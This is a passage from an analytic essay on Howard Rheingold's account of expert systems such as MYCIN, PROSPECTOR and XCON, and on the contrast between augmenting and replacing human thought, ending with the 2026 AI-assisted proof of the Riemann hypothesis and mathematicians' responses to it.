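| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Rheingold is right that MYCIN received the highest rating. But it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, too small a difference over ten cases to show that it was better. The results support the more modest claim that, on paper, MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. This was still remarkable for a 1970s program, especially since the judges rejected more than a third of its prescriptions and an even larger share of everyone else's.

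The essay calls MYCIN "80 percent as effective" as expert physicians, a figure Rheingold attributes only to research at the Stanford Medical School. The figure doesn't fit this test, in which the faculty averaged 55.5 per cent to MYCIN's 65, and it isn't in his account of the test in the book.

He introduces the test there as something like Turing's, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine, but the judges in the MYCIN study rated only the quality of the prescriptions. He also says the test was about diagnosis, but the judges were rating treatment. None of the doctors worked with MYCIN's advice, so the study can't support his later claim that the program improved doctors' diagnoses. Yu and colleagues, several of whom had helped build MYCIN, wrote that its effect on patient care remained to be investigated.

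### The molybdenum deposit

PROSPECTOR was a program for finding minerals, written at SRI International in Menlo Park. In the essay, Rheingold credits it with locating some molybdenum and thinks the find could be worth tens of millions of dollars. In the book, he states that value as a fact. He gives neither the location nor a source, so the story is hard to check.

"It's hard to argue with a molybdenum deposit," he writes in both places. Even if every detail is right, one success is little evidence of how reliable the program was. A mining company would also want to know how many other sites PROSPECTOR had recommended, what the drills found there, and whether geologists would have drilled in the same place without it.

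### What became of the systems

MYCIN never became part of routine medical care. A few years after the test, Buchanan, in *Expert Systems*, called it a classic that was "not actively used" and said its medical knowledge was out of date. Being up to date had been one of its strengths in 1979, but specialists had to keep revising the rules to maintain that. Using it also took some patience, because someone had to type in the answers to all its questions, which run to number 43 in the sample consultation.

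Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they could work well inside their narrow field but fail badly just outside it. In 1981 Buchanan observed that they contained little knowledge of their own limits. MYCIN had rules linking symptoms to infections, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik pointed out in *Expert Systems* (1986) that it had no model of how the body works or how a disease causes symptoms. It therefore could not fall back on physiology in an unusual case, as a doctor can.

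The same article describes one of the great commercial successes, R1 (later XCON), a program that checked computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. It made sure each order included all the necessary parts and worked out how they fitted together. By 1986 it handled over 97 per cent of orders for the company's VAX-11 machines. The company had nearly cancelled it three times, because managers expected expert performance and the prototype made mistakes. The program took more than 50 person-years of work and grew from about 700 rules to 3,500, partly because the company kept adding new types of computer. Bobrow and colleagues judged the upkeep expensive but well worthwhile.

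Rheingold wrote at the height of the boom. In *Knowledge Science and Technology*, Gaines (2000) recalls that over 7,500 people attended the field's main international conference in 1985, and that it felt like a rock concert. A forecast from that year put 1990 sales of expert systems at $810 million, up from $74 million, and sales of special computers for AI at almost twice that. The market for those machines collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software. By 2000, according to Gaines, the forecasts had not come true and most of the companies selling tools for building expert systems had disappeared. Teknowledge, founded by Feigenbaum and his associates in 1981, survived with about fifty employees.

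Expert system technology survived better than the industry did. Much of it became part of ordinary business software under the name "business rules", which let managers state a company's procedures without writing a conventional program. Some firms also kept building traditional expert systems. At the drug company Eli Lilly, one took over the job of spotting problems in fermentation tanks from a specialist named Phil, which saved him 40 hours a month. His colleagues called it "Phil in a box". It paged him or an assistant when it detected a problem or an uncertain case. Phil took early retirement in 1993.

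## Replacing human thought or extending it

In chapter 7, Rheingold says in his own voice that AI's founders wanted to replace the scientist. He is more careful in chapter 13, where he writes that AI researchers appear "to many other people" to be more interested in replacing human intelligence than extending it. To him, Avron Barr's work seems to come from the same idea as Licklider's. The passages don't strictly contradict each other, since McCarthy could have wanted one thing in 1956 and Barr another in 1983. But a reader of chapter 7 would expect an AI researcher to want to replace human thought rather than extend it.

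Later in the chapter, Rheingold writes that the point of building expert systems is "not to outdo the brain" but to help people reason about a complicated world. The quotation from Barr that opens the chapter fits this aim less well. Barr says that the human mind has "known bugs" and is easily misled. He expects intelligent systems to know more than any individual about what is going on in a multinational company or a city, and to explain to each person their part of the task. Licklider wanted people to set the goals and machines to do the routine work, but Barr doesn't say who sets the goals.

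### Barr and the transfer of expertise

Barr came to AI through work on teaching software. He dropped out of graduate school in physics at Berkeley and took a programming job at a Stanford laboratory that studied instructional technology. Over the next several years he helped design a program to teach beginners the language BASIC. The usual BASIC software stopped at a misplaced parenthesis and printed something like "Syntax Error". Barr's group wanted theirs to give a hint about what had gone wrong, because programmers rarely get anything right the first time and learn by finding their mistakes. He needed AI techniques to do this. He then became a graduate student at Stanford, where he and Feigenbaum planned to finish a handbook of AI by the end of the summer, but it took them five and a half years.

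Builders of expert systems had first added explanations to help themselves and their users, but Barr argued that learning from experts, explaining one's reasoning and teaching others are as fundamental to intelligence as solving hard problems. He called this combination "transfer of expertise." Rheingold links it to augmentation because a program that teaches leaves its user knowing more. Transfer of expertise was still mostly a goal, as Clancey had found when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules.

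Barr was also interested in what happens when experts disagree. A program that satisfied one specialist might still seem wrong to another. Buchanan's solution was to put one person in charge. Barr wanted the program to record its old decisions, including the wrong ones, and where the experts differed.

Barr described how two experts might work through a disagreement. They first establish where they agree, then look for the exact point where they differ. They often discover that they have been using a term in different senses or have different goals. One may then admit to being wrong, or both may keep their views. They may also look for an experiment that could settle the matter, or agree to wait for new knowledge. He called the idea "Consensys" and hoped that something like it could eventually help diplomats and arms-control negotiators.

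The procedure seems sensible for two doctors who both want the patient to recover. But arms negotiators may understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things, and Barr's steps would only make their conflict clearer. In chapter 14, Rheingold describes a different way to help groups think. Murray Turoff, a designer of computer conferencing systems, suggested in 1976 that people linked by computer could show a "collective intelligence" higher than any member's, and that this might do more good than all the AI research up to then. In his systems, people did the reasoning and computers passed on and sorted their messages. Barr wanted the program to represent the experts' reasoning as well.

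### The comparison with flight

In 1963, Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman compared AI researchers to people who had once pointed to birds as proof that something heavier than air could fly. In their comparison, the brain was similar proof that a physical thing could think. Seymour Papert added in 1972 that people came to understand how birds fly by understanding flight, "not birds".

Barr developed the comparison with flight in 1983. Someone who has only studied birds will describe flight in terms of feathers, wings and flapping. Once inventors started building machines, they found that stiff wings worked too, and each new design taught them something about what flight required. They could also try designs that evolution never had. Barr thought research on intelligence could progress in the same way, and might produce kinds of intelligence as different from ours as a jet plane is from an eagle.

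The comparison with flight is a good answer to anyone who says that a machine can't be intelligent because it doesn't work like a brain. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov without choosing its moves the way he did. The comparison is weaker as a prediction, because anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, while people who watched MacHack win at chess couldn't agree on whether they had seen any intelligence.

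It is also hard to reconcile with augmentation, since it gives no reason why machine intelligence would stop advancing at the point where it is most helpful to people. Barr's answer was that companies would have to sell expert systems to people with problems to solve, so the products would be "engineered to our minds." He admitted that nobody could foresee what those products would be. Vladimir Zworykin, a pioneer of television, had reportedly expected medical students to use television to watch operations.

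But many customers just want the problem solved and don't care about getting better at solving it, so the market could equally favour replacement. Barr also had a commercial interest in the question. Learning Guild's *Avron Barr* calls him the founder of Teknowledge. In chapter 13, Rheingold describes Teknowledge as the first company in the expert systems business, but credits it to Feigenbaum and unnamed associates.

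### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, thought the whole project was based on a mistake. In a 1983 interview he said it was "simply absurd" to think that anyone could, for example, observe a very wise teacher and capture her essence to any significant degree, and he called people with that ambition "simply deluded." He saw expert systems as part of a wider habit of treating every problem as solvable by the kind of analysis computers do.

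The example was aimed at people like Barr, who specialised in educational systems. Rheingold writes that Barr "does not feel that he is deluded", but the reply he quotes doesn't address this. Barr agrees that there are ethical dangers and says that artificial intelligence doesn't exist yet. He expects the research to eventually produce a tool that "truly understands human inquiries", and he isn't sure that people are ready for it.

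Barr could have given a better reply. Knowledge engineers did more than observe the expert. They also questioned her and let her correct the program. Nor did they need her essence, since MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did without containing anyone's wisdom. That works for a narrow medical problem, but it doesn't help much with teaching, where much of the skill may lie in noticing what confuses a particular child. By the early 1990s, some knowledge engineers had accepted part of Weizenbaum's point and had come to see a knowledge base as a model of some part of the world, made with a specialist's help, rather than a copy of what was in the specialist's head.

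Chapter 14 includes a second warning from Weizenbaum. He argued that computers embody the most machine-like part of human nature, and that people were already letting them take over the management of civilisation. He thought that before handing over more decisions, people should stop believing that everything important in human life is computable.

Rheingold thinks it is "not at all paranoid" to be suspicious of a technology that came from the Defense Department. But he also argues that a population with cheap computers and its own networks has a strong defence against centrally organised tyranny. His argument addresses the fear that the wrong people will control the machines, but not Weizenbaum's objection that some decisions shouldn't go to a machine at all, whoever owns it.

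### Scarce doctors

Rheingold himself worries that people give too much weight to a medical program's advice because it comes from a computer. He weighs this against the shortage of doctors. There are too few experts fighting epidemics and famine, and even major medical centres lack specialists in some fields. Scanners are so expensive that only wealthy or well-insured patients benefit from them, whereas a program's cost per patient could be "absurdly low".

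I find this the most persuasive thing in the chapter

, because many of those patients would otherwise have had no specialist. But the small-town hospital in his opening story has a pathologist, clinical tests and a well-stocked pharmacy. MYCIN worked from laboratory results and recommended drugs, so a clinic without laboratory tests or drugs would have gained little from it.

Another program, CADUCEUS, shows how hard it is to separate extending human thought from replacing it, which Rheingold treats as different aims. Jack Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and the AI researcher Harry Pople were trying to put Myers's diagnostic skill into a program that covered the whole range of medicine. They wanted something a physician could use "instead of going to the library or consulting a specialist." Such a program would extend the physician's thinking by replacing the specialist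 the physician would otherwise have consulted.

Rheingold's main evidence that expert systems extend human judgment is his claim that doctors who used MYCIN "ended up making accurate diagnoses more often" than before. He gives no source, and the blinded test can't serve as one. To test the claim, researchers would have to assign similar cases at random to doctors with and without MYCIN, then check their diagnoses. Even a very good program might not help, since doctors could ignore it when it was right or follow it when it was wrong. MYCIN was still experimental, so probably few doctors had used it long enough to improve.

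### Who should decide

After listing the expert systems then in use, Rheingold says the debate about whether computers should have a role in medicine, air traffic control, nuclear power plants or nuclear weapons is only beginning. One program on his list, TATR, already helped the US Air Force plan attacks on enemy airbases, but he does not comment on this.

He returns to the question on the book's last page. He writes that people must decide whether computers will be "our masters, our servants, or our partners", and which tasks to trust to people and which to machines. He wants as many citizens as possible to take part, "not just the experts", and to make some of the decisions soon, while the technology is young. In chapter 8 he declined to discuss Weizenbaum's ethical argument at length, but here he asks the same question as Weizenbaum. He doesn't suggest how citizens might decide, such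 as through elections or laws.

### A partnership that might not last

At the end of chapter 13, Rheingold considers the possibility that Barr and his colleagues will eventually move beyond technologies that "augment, but do not surpass, human intelligence." He recalls that Licklider saw symbiosis as an intermediate step, and supposes it might last "only a few human generations". He also thinks even the boldest AI experts may be underestimating how much will change in the next fifty or a hundred years.

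This makes the contrast between augmentation and replacement partly a matter of timing. Someone could build tools for people in 1985 and still expect machines to do the thinking in 2085. The flight comparison supports that expectation, because if intelligence can take forms unlike ours, there is no obvious reason for it to stop at our level. Rheingold sounds more excited than worried about this prospect, and he doesn't discuss what people would do once the partnership ended.

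In a recent partnership in mathematics, the machine took the lead. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

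*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's letter about how they did it. Alpöge had them combine two quite different ideas that worked in a much simpler version of the problem, then guided them to a similar situation in the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His example is an older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that works for a related problem about polynomials. It uses multiplicity, which is the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating the function, but they can't differentiate a whole number in the ordinary way. Alpöge and Claude looked at imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum that counts primes up to *X*, Claude suggested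 a chain of √*X* lifts, which is a thousand lifts if *X* is a million. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians.

At the start, this looks like Licklider's symbiosis, with a person choosing the goal and the approach. But Claude then suggested a mathematical idea of the kind Licklider had reserved for people. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge had guided it for months. Alpöge's letter supports the claim that he guided Claude, but it can't show that Claude would have failed without him, since nobody reports having had Claude try alone. The letter also describes the human share of the work shrinking over time, which is roughly what Licklider expected to happen to symbiosis in general.

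### Proof without understanding

Ten weeks earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a statement that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists feared that AI companies would produce answers too quickly for anyone to do this work, and that mathematicians would stop passing ideas on to each other.

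The Riemann proof fits their description quite well. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof records every step but lacks an explanation a person can follow. Clancey's students had a similar problem with MYCIN's rules. By Barr's standard, a system should also be able to teach what it knows, and at that point the proof had taught mathematicians very little.

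That may change. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, and Tao has proposed that mathematicians give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI's proof too. The medallists could accept that and still ask who will pay those mathematicians, or give them time to finish before the next proof arrives.

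### What Rheingold said later

In February 1996, Rheingold admitted on his website that he had been too optimistic about expert systems, which had not developed as far as he and others had hoped. He wrote that *Tools for Thought* had mostly aged well as a forecast, but that the chapter on knowledge engineers "missed the boat the real future happened to be on" (Rheingold, 1996). He said the lesson was to "look past the nomenclature" but didn't explain what he meant. He may have meant that he had paid too much attention to the label "expert system" and too little to what people would do with computers.

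In Dawson's *Howard Rheingold on human cooperation* (2023), a podcast interview, Rheingold says large language models could become "the symbiotic thinking partners that Licklider talked about". Researchers spent decades programming computers to manipulate symbols, he says, whereas these models find statistical connections in the text that people have put online. He says a user could train one on their own notes and, as he puts it, "jam with yourself." He declines to say whether AI threatens human existence, because he doesn't think he has the technical knowledge.

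Rheingold is less hopeful about how people will use AI. He thinks language models are helping people spread misinformation faster than others can learn to recognise it, and he doubts that engineers can stop the models from making things up. His solution is education, though he complains that schools still don't teach students how to avoid being fooled when they search online. He expects the benefits to go mainly to people who are fairly well educated and willing to train themselves. He recalls that Engelbart kept making a similar point, that better tools need to come with better training.

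In an interview, Rheingold describes asking ChatGPT for the main arguments about how human altruism evolved. Three seconds later he had an answer that he judged correct and exhaustive. He could judge it because he had taught a seminar on cooperation. He also mentions a lawyer who got into trouble for citing nonexistent cases from ChatGPT.
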